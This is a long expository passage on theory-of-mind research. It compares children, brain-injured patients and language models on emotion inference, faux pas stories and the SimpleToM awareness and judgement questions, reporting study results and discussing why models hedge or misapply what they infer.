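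The researchers took 20 background situations like this one and systematically varied the character's wishes, her view of the situation and the outcome, which gave 1,280 questions. They also asked some questions in reverse. For example, a participant might learn that Amy got into the private college and felt disappointed, then have to work out which college she had wanted. Speakers do this when they judge from a listener's reaction what she had hoped to hear.

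Bayes' rule shows how such an inference works. Suppose a friend thinks at first that Amy is equally likely to prefer either college. Suppose also that Amy would look disappointed 80% of the time after missing her preferred college and 10% of the time after getting into it. If the private college accepts her, the state college rejects her and she looks disappointed, the probability that she wanted the state college is

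(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

Gandhi and colleagues compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other participants, and each model's answer with the majority answer of all participants. The table gives the share of matching answers for some of the text-only questions.

| What the participant had to infer | Guessing | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's emotion | 25% | 64% | 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
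| What the character wanted | 50% | 86% | 89% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Whether she felt in control | 50% | 73% | 87% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Whether she felt safe | 50% | 70% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

On most questions, the models agreed with the majority about as often as people did, and sometimes more often. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised agreement by about seven percentage points on average, and from 71% to 89% for GPT-4 Turbo's inferences about what a character wanted.

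A system that always names the most common reaction can score higher than most people on this measure without any information about a particular listener, because the majority answer leaves out individual differences. Gandhi and colleagues partly addressed this problem by drawing 20 answers from each model and comparing their spread with the spread of people's answers. The models came closer to the human spread than guessing evenly among the options would have, especially when they had to infer what had happened. But a correct prediction that a third of people would be angry doesn't establish whether Jill would be.

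Psychologists may not agree with ordinary people about the right answer. Gandhi and colleagues first used psychological theory to assign an emotion to each story. For instance, they assigned relief to stories in which a character expected a safe outcome and got one. In the stories about safety and expectation, people agreed with the majority 69% of the time but with the theory only 41% of the time. If the researchers had graded answers against the theory, a model that answered as people do would have looked incompetent.

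In conversation, a speaker can also watch the listener's face, which a model that has only a user's typed messages can't do. Adding a picture of the character's expression raised agreement about her emotion, but in the stories about wishes and control it lowered Claude's agreement about what had happened from 87% to 73%. Claude apparently had trouble combining the face with the rest of the story. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* reports that GPT-4o did better than people at judging states of mind from photographs of eyes alone, though worse when the photographs were upside down.

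### A different order of difficulty

More recent models do very well on standard tests of emotion. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 46 kinds of psychological test, rewritten as short scenes with multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The models ranged from 2023 releases to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max from late 2025. Most scores on the emotion tests were between 80% and 95%. On questions about what another person perceives, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The human annotators agreed with one another on all of these questions.

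Tong and colleagues also arranged several of the tests by the age at which children usually pass them. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions, which children understand at about six, but only 62% on a much easier test of judging whether someone knows something, given what they have seen. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older and smaller model, scored 71% on hidden emotions but 5% on the earliest test, in which one person likes what another dislikes.

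A child with these results would be very unusual. Grazzani and colleagues describe the psychologist Henry Wellman's scale, in which children learn, in order, that people can want different things, believe different things, lack knowledge, hold false beliefs and hide their feelings. Children who understand hidden emotions have normally passed the earlier steps. Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn the patterns from text, whereas children build on what they see and do. The scores alone cannot confirm this, but it is plausible, because novels and advice columns often describe people who smile when they are upset, while writers seldom explain that someone who hasn't looked in a drawer doesn't know what is in it.

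How Tong and colleagues made the test may have inflated some scores. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the additional scenes for 44 of the 46 tests and also supplied answers. When human annotators disagreed with those answers, the researchers revised or removed the question. This probably made the remaining questions easier for GPT-5.1, one of the models they tested. The advantage was not decisive, since Qwen3-235B did about as well overall. It also cannot explain GPT-5.1's 62% on seeing and knowing, because removing questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong should have raised that score too.

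The multiple-choice format also made the task easier, since the correct feeling was always one of four options. But the models had to answer immediately, and Gandhi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually helps, so the 62% may understate what GPT-5.1 can do. Its predecessor, GPT-5, also scored nearly perfectly on SimpleToM's awareness questions, so recent models can probably connect seeing with knowing in at least some cases. The wording of the questions probably matters a good deal.

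### Whose facts the prediction uses

High scores on emotion tests do not show that a model would predict Little Red Riding Hood's feelings correctly. Amy knows which college has accepted her, so comparing her wishes with the facts gives the same answer as comparing them with her beliefs. A question about hidden emotions requires the model to distinguish what a person feels from what she shows, but the person need not be mistaken about anything. In both cases, a model could answer correctly using *f*(*d*, *w*).

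SimpleToM is closer to the fairy tale, although it tests predictions of behaviour instead of feelings. GPT-5 nearly always answered correctly that characters like Mary, whose Pringles were mouldy, were unaware of the problem, but it often mispredicted what they would do. Many four- and five-year-olds make a similar mistake when they say that Little Red Riding Hood doesn't know about the wolf and then call her afraid. Both the child and the model can report what the character knows, but they do not reliably use it in the next answer. The causes may be quite different, since a child has to ignore a frightening wolf, while a model may be following the usual association between mould and complaints, or between wolves and fear.

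The fairy tale would be a poor test for a model that has read many versions of it. A new story with the same structure would be better, and ordinary chatbot requests can provide one. Suppose a user wants help writing a cheerful message to her colleagues about a grant she thinks she has won, and attaches a letter that turns her down on its second page. She is still happy because she has read only the first page. If the model starts by consoling her, it is responding to disappointment she doesn't feel yet, though it has to recognise that she is about to feel it in order to break the news well.

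## The faux pas test in children and in language models

Children can usually work out that someone has a false belief at about four, and how that belief makes the person feel at six or seven. Most are not good at recognising a faux pas until they are between nine and eleven. Understanding a faux pas story requires both inferences at once, along with some idea of what is polite to say.

### Four questions for one point

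Baron-Cohen and colleagues designed their 1999 test for children aged seven to eleven, who were too old for most existing tests of theory of mind. It has ten stories. After the one about the curtains, a child says whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and what it was. The child then answers a question about the facts of the story and another about the speaker's knowledge, "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" The child earns one point for the story only if all four answers are correct.

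This scoring is strict. If a child had an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, she would pass a story with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and average 6.6 out of ten. The table gives the children's mean scores.

| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Girls did better than boys at every age. The gap was widest at age nine (2.6 stories) and had shrunk to 0.6 by eleven.

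All the children had passed false-belief tests, and they failed more stories than belief questions. Misjudging what the speaker knew therefore can't explain all their failures. If a boy fails five stories but gets only two belief questions wrong, then in at least three of those stories he knew that the speaker was ignorant and still made some other mistake, such as saying that nobody had said anything wrong.

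A child who gives that answer may not have noticed the blunder, or may think that an honest mistake isn't wrong. When Strachan and colleagues gave the stories to adults, several took the second view, saying that the speaker had done nothing wrong because he had forgotten the relevant fact. They understood the speaker's state of mind, but would have failed the story under the 1999 rules.

### Autism, friendships and brain injury

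The 1999 paper also describes children with Asperger syndrome, which doctors now consider part of autism, or with autism and no intellectual disability. The researchers chose children who had passed first- and second-order false-belief tests. These children still recognised fewer faux pas than typically developing children, and the difference remained when the researchers added control stories in which nobody blunders. Some of the children with these diagnoses recognised faux pas in the stories but still committed them themselves.

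Scores on the test are nevertheless related to how well children get on with each other. In 2005 the psychologists Robin Banerjee and Dawn Watling reported that children whose classmates rejected them did worse on faux pas stories than other children. The influence could run in either direction, since children who miss faux pas may offend people, and having few friends gives a child fewer chances to learn what offends them.

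Adults can lose the ability to recognise faux pas after brain damage. In 1998 Valerie Stone, Simon Baron-Cohen and the neurologist Robert Knight tested five patients with damage to both sides of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They did well on simpler theory-of-mind tests but had trouble with faux pas. Five other patients, with damage to the upper left part of the frontal lobe, had difficulty only when a task made heavy demands on memory.

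The adult test scores each ability separately, so it can help locate a patient's difficulty. Stone and Baron-Cohen give examples of wrong answers in their scoring guide. In one story, Tim spills coffee in a restaurant and asks another customer to mop it up, thinking he works there. A patient with a brain injury thought Tim was ordering an equal to get down on his knees. In another story, Jake has won a writing competition and tells Christine that all the other entries were terrible, not knowing that hers was one of them. A patient thought Jake was gloating to put her down.

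Both patients saw that the remark was offensive but wrongly thought the speaker had meant to insult. Some patients with amygdala damage missed the offence. After a story in which a neighbour mistakes a three-year-old girl for a boy, one of them objected only to the neighbour calling the child little.

Evidence from a much larger group is harder to interpret. In *Evidence of the role of the cerebellum in cognitive theory of mind*, Beuriat, Cohen-Zimerman and colleagues (2022) compared 193 American veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War with 52 uninjured veterans. The groups did about equally well on the Strange Stories, a test about lies, bluffs and other remarks that aren't literally true, but the injured veterans did worse on faux pas. Beuriat and colleagues give the probability of such a difference arising by chance as 0.008 in the text and 0.08 in a table. Their test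 statistic (U = 3816.5) corresponds to 0.008.

They treat the faux pas test mainly as a measure of inferring feelings, which would mean that the injured veterans had lost some affective theory of mind. But an overall score does not show whether someone missed a feeling or misread an intention, and patients like those in the scoring guide get the intention wrong. The injured veterans also had somewhat poorer working memory, which may matter in stories with several people and facts.

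### The first results with models

Early results with language models were mixed. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) concluded in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* that models struggled, although Holl-Etten and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 scored 73% and GPT-4 scored 74% in that study.

Shapira and colleagues attribute many apparently correct answers to the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot. Readers tend to see more understanding in a program's words than is there, so a vague answer about someone being upset can look like insight. When the researchers had models write faux pas stories, some produced new ones, but these stories left nothing for the reader to infer.

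Strachan and colleagues avoided much of the uncertainty about vague answers by scoring only the belief question. They used ten stories from the children's test and five new ones. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each went through all 15 stories in 15 separate chats, and 51 people took the same test.

GPT-4 did clearly worse than people, and GPT-3.5 failed almost every story. LLaMA2-70B did better than people and answered every question correctly in 14 of its 15 chats. This was odd because LLaMA2-70B was the weakest of the three models on the other tests, which covered irony, hints and the Strange Stories. GPT-4 matched or beat people on all of these other tests.

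The two GPT models recognised that the listener would feel hurt and sometimes explained why, so their failures did not come from missing the offence. Most of their errors were replies that the story did not make clear what the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker had known.

### Why GPT-4 did not commit itself

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The failure-of-inference hypothesis is that the models cannot work out what the speaker knew, perhaps because the story leaves out the social norm that makes the remark a blunder. The Buridan's ass hypothesis is that they generate the right explanation but cannot rank it above the alternatives. It is named after a donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equal piles of hay. The hyperconservatism hypothesis is that the models identify the speaker's ignorance as the most likely explanation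 but are too cautious to commit to it.

Rewording the question helps to separate these explanations. In one story, Richard forgets that James gave him a toy aeroplane for his birthday. The original question was whether Richard remembered, and the new one was whether it was more likely that he remembered or that he did not. A model that cannot infer what Richard knew should still fail. A model that cannot rank the two possibilities should call them equally likely, while one that is merely cautious should now answer correctly.

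GPT-4 chose the right answer every time, so it could produce the inference, and its original answers had understated its ability. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a further prompt on about 3% of the stories and did not recognise the faux pas on about 9%.

A model could get a perfect score on the reworded question without using the story, by always choosing "didn't know", because the speaker is ignorant in every story. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer had raised a similar worry about the first question, to which the right answer is always yes. Without giving GPT-4 a story, the reviewer asked it 15 times whether someone in the story had said something they should not have said, and it almost always said yes.

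Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories with three possible endings each. In one story, Michael was an awkward schoolboy who wrote poetry but is now much more confident. At a school reunion, he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't coming. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is.

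Compared with the neutral ending, people answered that the speaker didn't know more often after the faux pas ending, and that the speaker knew more often after the ending that implied knowledge. Both GPT models shifted in the same directions. LLaMA2-70B also chose "didn't know" more often after a faux pas, but it did not reliably distinguish the neutral ending from the one that implied knowledge. A tendency to assume the speaker didn't know probably explains much of its excellent score on the original test.

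GPT-4 was still sometimes unsure even when asked only which explanation was more likely. For neutral endings, it expressed doubt in 42 of 90 answers (47%), compared with 9% of people's answers. Its doubt was reasonable there, because a question about the bar doesn't indicate whether Amanda recognises Michael. But GPT-4 also expressed doubt in 17 of 90 answers about the endings that implied knowledge, while none of the 298 human answers did.

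### Telling a blunder from a harmless remark

The new stories also tested whether models report a faux pas where there is none. The table shows how often people and models answered that someone had said something they should not have. The last column gives the rate for faux pas endings minus the rate for neutral endings, in percentage points.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied | Faux pas minus neutral |
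|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6% | 19.3% | 30.1% | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15.5% | 27.8% | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 28.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The subtraction removes the advantage of always saying yes. Suppose a respondent has probability *p* of recognising whether a story ends with a faux pas or a neutral remark, and otherwise guesses "yes" with probability *g*. The respondent then says yes to a faux pas with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*g* and to a neutral remark with probability (1 − *p*)*g*. The difference is *p*, regardless of *g*.

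All three models detected every faux pas, so on those endings alone they would look equally good and better than people. GPT-4 was best at telling faux pas endings from neutral ones, while GPT-3.5 found fault with most harmless remarks and LLaMA2-70B with all of them. A chatbot like LLaMA2-70B would be of little use for checking a message for tact, since it would object even to a harmless question such as where the bar is.

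The lead over people needs some qualification, because people lose points if they notice a blunder but don't think an honest mistake is wrong, as some adults did on the original stories. The endings that imply knowledge are also a poor test of false alarms. For example, asking a man who has outgrown his awkward years whether he still writes poetry could well embarrass him. People and GPT-4 objected to such remarks about equally often.

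### What might have caused the caution

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to stop it from inventing facts. "Lisa didn't know" isn't in the text, so a model trained this way may avoid asserting it. A reviewer objected that the same caution should have made GPT-4 fail the test of hints, which also depends on what the speaker leaves unsaid. The researchers replied that a question about a hint invites speculation, while the belief question requires the model to speculate and then commit to an answer.

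This is plausible, but the experiments compared finished products and did not vary how developers had trained them. The rewording shows that GPT-4 could reach the right conclusion when offered two options, but not that it had already done so when it answered "unclear".

There is some reason to doubt that GPT-4 had worked through the possibilities when it left open whether the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues also rescored the answers to give credit whenever a model mentioned the speaker's ignorance as one possibility. According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, this raised the GPT models' scores only slightly, so most of the failed answers apparently did not mention that possibility. GPT-4 may have worked through the possibilities only when the question required a choice. Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT models can make such inferences but, unlike people, do not make them spontaneously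 to reduce uncertainty.

### When the prompt asks for one answer

If the wording of the question lowered GPT-4's score, a prompt that asks for a definite answer should raise it. Holl-Etten and colleagues (2026) tested such a prompt in November 2023, seven months after Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original stories. They instructed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to choose the single most likely answer, to be brief and to put themselves in the characters' shoes. They ran the adult test ten times each in English and German.

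GPT-4 scored 92% in both languages. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English and 80% in German. Holl-Etten and colleagues cite an earlier study in which typical adults scored 95% and adults with mild autistic traits scored 89%. Strachan and colleagues had found that GPT-4 answered correctly only about 60% of the time.

The prompt probably explains part of the improvement, but the two studies also differed in their stories, questions and scoring. Unlike the earlier study, Holl-Etten and colleagues did not mark down correct answers for containing words such as "maybe", and recorded those words separately. GPT-4 still used them in 36% of its English answers and 42% of its German ones, despite the instruction to give one answer.

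The total covers only the stories that contain a faux pas, so a model loses no points for reporting one in a story that has none. Given the false alarms that Strachan and colleagues found, GPT-3.5's 84% may overstate its ability.

One of the six scored questions in each story was about empathy. In one story, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and lets slip that she was going to wear it to Helen's surprise party, and the question is "How do you think Helen felt?" Holl-Etten and colleagues do not give a separate score for the empathy questions. They dropped one story because of missing answers, which left 54 scored questions per run, nine of them about empathy. GPT-4 lost an average of 4.4 points per run in English, so on average it could have answered anywhere from about half to all of the empathy questions correctly.

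On the curtains story, GPT-4 scored 50 of the 60 possible points in each language, which is what it would have scored by missing one question in every run. The missed question could have been the belief question, which in the adult version is whether Lisa knew who had bought the curtains. If so, the old difficulty persisted. Without scores for each question, this is a guess.

### Remarks that are only slightly hurtful

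In most faux pas stories, the offence is obvious. The Social Stories Questionnaire, a test for adults, also includes subtle offences. It has ten stories, each in three parts. Of the 30 parts, ten contain an obviously hurtful remark, ten a subtly hurtful one and ten none. For each part, the reader has to decide whether anything in it could have upset someone and, if so, pick out the line.

In one story, Linda opens the door to her old friend Kate, whom she hasn't seen for five years. Kate says that Linda has a few more lines on her face than she remembers. The story counts as an obvious case. Nothing suggests that Kate is missing a fact, so a reader can't find the faux pas by looking for someone's ignorance and has to rely more on judging what would hurt.

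GPT-4 found 63% of the hurtful remarks in English and 67% in German, while GPT-3.5 found 20% and 28%. In earlier research, women found 70%, men 60% and men with Asperger syndrome 50%.

GPT-4's average combines very different scores on obvious and subtle remarks. In English it found 9.1 of the ten obvious remarks but only 3.5 of the subtle ones, and in German 9.9 and 3.6. People's totals suggest that they miss many subtle remarks too, so the result doesn't put GPT-4 below most people. But it does limit what we can conclude from GPT-4's 92% on the faux pas test, because a model that notices Lisa's insult may still miss most of the small slights that make up ordinary tactlessness.

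### Newer models

The models in these studies are long out of date, and published results on newer ones seldom report faux pas stories separately. Tong and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.1 on CogToM, which includes a faux pas task. They group it with the tasks on non-literal language, on which most scores were between 80% and 95%. In the faux pas task, they ask only which remark was inappropriate, so a model doesn't have to decide whether there was a blunder at all or what the speaker knew. Those were the points on which models differed in 2023.

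In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) broke 895 short stories, including faux pas stories, into statements about what each character believes. Models had to label each statement in seven ways, one of which was whether the information was private to one character, shared by some or public.

This label was one of the hardest. GPT-5 chose it correctly 67% of the time, compared with 83% across all seven labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67% on this label and 86% overall. Some models answered all the ordinary questions about a story correctly but treated a character as if she knew about an event that happened while she was away. A model that made this mistake in a faux pas story would interpret an accidental offence as a deliberate insult.

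These figures average over seven kinds of story, so they are not pass rates on the faux pas test. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the correct labels, having matched human labels 94% of the time on 21 trial stories. Mistral-Small, a much smaller model than GPT-5, scored 75% on the same label. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from the definitions of "private", "shared" and "public" rather than from working out who knows a fact.

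### Children and GPT-4 fail on different questions

Many of the children in the 1999 study could say that the speaker did not know, but still failed the story because they got another question wrong. GPT-4, by contrast, recognised the offensive remark and the listener's hurt but failed the question about what the speaker knew.

Strachan and colleagues scored only the belief question, so their main result could not have shown any other kind of failure. But they also rescored the test under the original rules, which count all four questions, and the pattern stayed the same. In the later stories, GPT-4 detected every faux pas and rarely objected to a neutral remark. The contrast with the children is therefore probably real, at least for GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

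The children's success on the belief question may partly reflect guessing. The correct answer is always no, and a child who guesses between yes and no will be right half the time. GPT-4 could also say "unclear", an answer that people almost never gave. Some of the difference between children and models may therefore come from how willing they are to guess.

Even so, the result does not fit the view that language models track beliefs well but lack social judgement. If that view were right, GPT-4 would have known what Lisa believed but missed the rudeness. GPT-4 also differed from the brain-injured patients who wrongly thought that Jake was gloating, because it usually declined to settle on any intention.

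### Whether "it is unclear" was a mistake

The story does not say what Lisa knew, so "it is unclear" is literally true. One of the reviewers had the same reaction as GPT-4 to another story in the test, in which Kim has made an apple pie for a visiting relative, who says that he loves pies, except for apple. The accepted answer is that he didn't know what kind of pie it was. The reviewer thought he might have known and assumed that his hosts had forgotten his tastes. Something similar had happened with a banana cake to someone the reviewer knew.

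People do not fully agree on that story either. According to the reply in Nature Human Behaviour, 78% of people gave the accepted answer about the pie, compared with 92% about the curtains. The accepted answer is the majority's reading of the story rather than a fact stated in it.

Whether to commit to that reading depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose Lisa is equally likely to know or not to know that Jill has just bought the curtains, and that she would call them horrible 20% of the time if she didn't know and 2% of the time if she did. By Bayes' rule, if she calls them horrible, the probability that she didn't know is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 0.91.

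Now let a correct answer earn one point, a wrong one cost *c* points and "unclear" earn nothing. If *p* is the probability that "no" is correct, answering "no" earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than nothing only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The faux pas test penalizes a wrong answer no more than "unclear", so *c* is zero and guessing is always worthwhile. If developers penalize invented facts heavily enough to make *c* equal to 19, the threshold rises to 0.95, and a model that puts the probability at 0.91 should say "unclear". Two respondents with the same view of Lisa can therefore give different answers, and a low score on this question can result from a high threshold as well as from poor inference.

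"Unclear" is therefore a defensible report of what the text establishes, but it is an incomplete answer to the question as most people would understand it, because the evidence favours one explanation. GPT-4 also seems to have been more doubtful than some of the six new stories warranted, since it hesitated over some of the endings that implied knowledge and no human participant did.

A speaker can acknowledge uncertainty and still help the listener. If Jill asks a chatbot why her best friend was so rude, the answer "It is unclear whether Lisa knew" doesn't help her understand Lisa's behaviour. "She may not have realised that you had just bought them" is just as tentative, but it gives Jill the most likely explanation and a reason to forgive her friend.

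## Judging whether behaviour is appropriate

Judging whether an act is appropriate requires knowing which norm applies, as well as predicting how people will feel. A manager who tells an applicant that someone else got the job will disappoint her but does nothing improper. A guest who reads Jill's diary while she is making tea behaves badly even if Jill never finds out. Some norms are mere conventions, such as how to dress for a funeral. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* points out that others, such as those against lying and stealing, carry more moral weight.

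One person's reaction is good evidence of how that person feels, but it cannot establish a norm, because a norm belongs to a group. If Jill happened to enjoy blunt criticism, she would not mind what Lisa said about her curtains, but Lisa would still have been rude in a way that most hosts would resent.

To judge Lisa herself, we also need to know what she knew. Her remark broke a norm whatever she knew, but she deserves much less blame if she thought the previous owners had left the curtains behind. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* describes a theory in which people use two systems for such judgements, one to work out who caused the harm and one to work out what that person intended. A judge who ignored Lisa's beliefs would condemn her as if she had insulted Jill on purpose, while one who knew both women's beliefs but not the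 norm would see no reason for anyone to apologise.

### Children object to broken rules before they pass false-belief tests

In 2008 the psychologists Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds learned a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it broke no rule. Children of both ages protested or corrected the puppet more often when it made a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. Most children at these ages fail the standard false-belief test.

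Three-year-olds protest when someone uses an object wrongly, even if they have seen an adult use it correctly only once (*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*). They also object when someone destroys another person's property (*The emergence of human prosociality*). Even infants seem to connect conformity with approval. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) found that 11-month-olds' pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when others excluded someone who had behaved like everyone else or welcomed someone who had behaved differently.

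Children enforce rules before they pass the standard false-belief tests, which counts against the idea that social judgement develops only once they can infer beliefs. Rule enforcement may still require some understanding of minds, since a child has to see that the puppet is trying to play the game. But she can hold it to the rules without working out that it believes something false.

Knowledge of norms also helps people infer beliefs, as in the curtains story. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* notes that moral judgement can influence theory of mind as well as depend on it. The two abilities seem to develop partly side by side, and children later learn to combine them.

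### Excusing someone who did not know

Children need this combination to judge someone who breaks a rule by accident. In 2011 Melanie Killen and her colleagues told children aged about three to seven a story about a pupil who throws away a paper bag while tidying up, unaware that it contains a classmate's cupcake. Children who failed a false-belief test were more likely to think that the pupil had meant harm. In a second experiment, children who failed the test also found it more acceptable to punish the pupil than those who passed. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* cautions that passing a false-belief test also takes general mental skills such as self-control, so belief inference may not fully explain the difference between the two groups.

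By the age of five, children value an explanation that reveals a mistaken belief. In an experiment from *Five‐year‐old children value reasons in apologies for belief‐based accidents*, two people each ripped up someone else's picture on purpose and apologised, but only one added that she had thought the picture was hers. The children then chose which person they would rather help, play with or trust with a toy. The explanation matters because the act looks malicious without it.

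Some teenagers also find it hard to excuse accidents. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports that teenagers raised in institutions judged accidental harm to be worse than a failed attempt to cause harm, while other teenagers judged the reverse. The teenagers raised in institutions also did worse on theory-of-mind tests. By contrast, according to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, people with psychopathy judge accidental harm less severely than others do, perhaps because they respond less to the victim's distress.

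In both the children in Killen's study and these teenagers, harsh judgements of accidents were associated with difficulty inferring beliefs. Many language models also judge accidents harshly, even though they can correctly say that the person did not know they would cause harm.

### One story and three questions

In SimpleToM's story about Mary and the mouldy Pringles, the correct answers are that she doesn't know about the mould, that she will pay for the chips and that paying was reasonable. Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation in which people lack information, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden flaws. They kept the 1,147 stories in which none of three human annotators found a fault.

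The table gives the share of correct answers for eight of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
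| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The last three models date from 2025. Newer models were not consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-5 on both of the harder questions although it came out seven months earlier, and o1 did worse on them than its preview version. Gu and colleagues also collected human answers to all three questions for 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy stayed fairly steady across the questions, without the steep drop seen in the models.

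These models readily answered that Mary was unaware, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 gave no definite answer on what Lisa knew about the curtains. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. Asking whether Mary is "likely to be aware" invites a best guess, as did the reworded faux pas question that GPT-4 answered correctly.

Tests in other settings point to a similar gap. *EnactToM* (2026), which tests models as agents in a simulated environment, reports that several models answered direct questions about mental states much better than they completed tasks that depended on those states. *DialToM* (2026) notes that models were also better at tracking mental states than at predicting the resulting behaviour on another test, RecToM.

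### Knowing when to consider another mind

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer mental states but do not reliably apply what they infer. In one example, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the heavy box towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. It gave the same answer when asked to reason step by step, writing that the neighbour would be concerned about safety. It noted that the neighbour knew nothing about the snake and would probably offer to help only when the prompt also told it to consider what each person was aware of.

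The next table shows how different kinds of help affected the answers about whether the character's behaviour was reasonable.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning about what each person is aware of | 86.7% | 79.9% | 77.8% |
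| The same, plus the reminder | 94.7% | 90.7% | 96.5% |

The fourth row is the most informative because its prompt leaves out what Mary knew. The models inferred it and used it in their judgements. GPT-4o seems to have needed both the hint and the reasoning, since its score rose only to 20.5% when its general instructions included a similar hint but no request to reason step by step.

In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into two steps, a distinction that fits these results. The first step is deciding whether to consider another mind at all, and how many levels of belief to consider. The second is correctly inferring what that mind contains. A person who never considers what Lisa knew makes a different mistake from one who considers it and gets it wrong.

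Wagner and colleagues argue that most tests of language models measure only the second step, the inference itself, because the question reveals how many levels of belief to consider. To check this, they asked models how many levels of belief each question from two existing tests required. GPT-3.5 had trouble, but GPT-4o was nearly perfect, so the inference was mainly what made those tests difficult for it.

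Only SimpleToM's awareness question directs the model's attention to what the character knows. For the most part, the three models in the table could reason about that knowledge but did not recognise when they needed to. GPT-4o's 42.2% after a reminder fits this description less well. The prompt then included GPT-4o's own statement that the character was unaware, which was nearly always correct, but the model still called most of the characters unreasonable.

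More reasoning does not help if it is about the wrong things. Raising o1's reasoning effort increased its judgement score only from 32.5% to 33.3%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable models on theory-of-mind tasks, and that extra effort made o3 and o4-mini worse. By contrast, in *BASIS* (2026), a test of models in interactive tasks, results generally improved when models explicitly used the mental states they had inferred.

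### Other explanations for the low scores

Some of the gap may come from a preference for negative answers. In SimpleToM, the correct answer about awareness is always "no" and the correct judgement is always "reasonable". A model that always chose the negative answer would therefore score 100% on awareness and 0% on judgement without understanding the stories. When Saxena and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it scored 100% on awareness and 3.1% on judgement. A high awareness score may not require much understanding, since Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% while a model three times its size from the same family scored 62.1%.

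Control stories in which Mary sees the mould and buys the chips anyway would reveal such a preference. Gu and colleagues left out such stories because a model could answer questions about them from the facts alone. But using both kinds of story would show whether a model's judgement changes with what Mary knows. The preference also can't explain the errors about what Mary will do, since both answer options for that question are actions.

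The wording of the judgement question could itself mislead a model. It contrasts what the character did with what she would have done had she known. For example, stating that Mary paid for the chips and did not report the mould suggests that she could have reported it. Gu and colleagues tried several other versions on three models, and none raised a score above 30%, but the alternative questions they list keep this contrast. People coped with the contrast, so it at most partly excuses the models' low scores.

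Scores can also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Qwen-2.5-7B got 23.4% of the judgements right in the original study by Gu and colleagues and 74.0% in the study by Saxena and colleagues, while Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 54.6% to 26.2%. Gu and colleagues asked models to reply with the letter of an answer, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave each option, which may account for some of the difference. Scores for small models are therefore weak evidence either way.

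Saxena and colleagues also gave models a solved question from the same family of stories before the test question. This raised Llama's score on predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. If both tasks relied on a single ability that the example helped the model use, both scores should have gone up. Predicting what an uninformed person will do and recognising that her action is reasonable given what she knows may be separate skills for a model.

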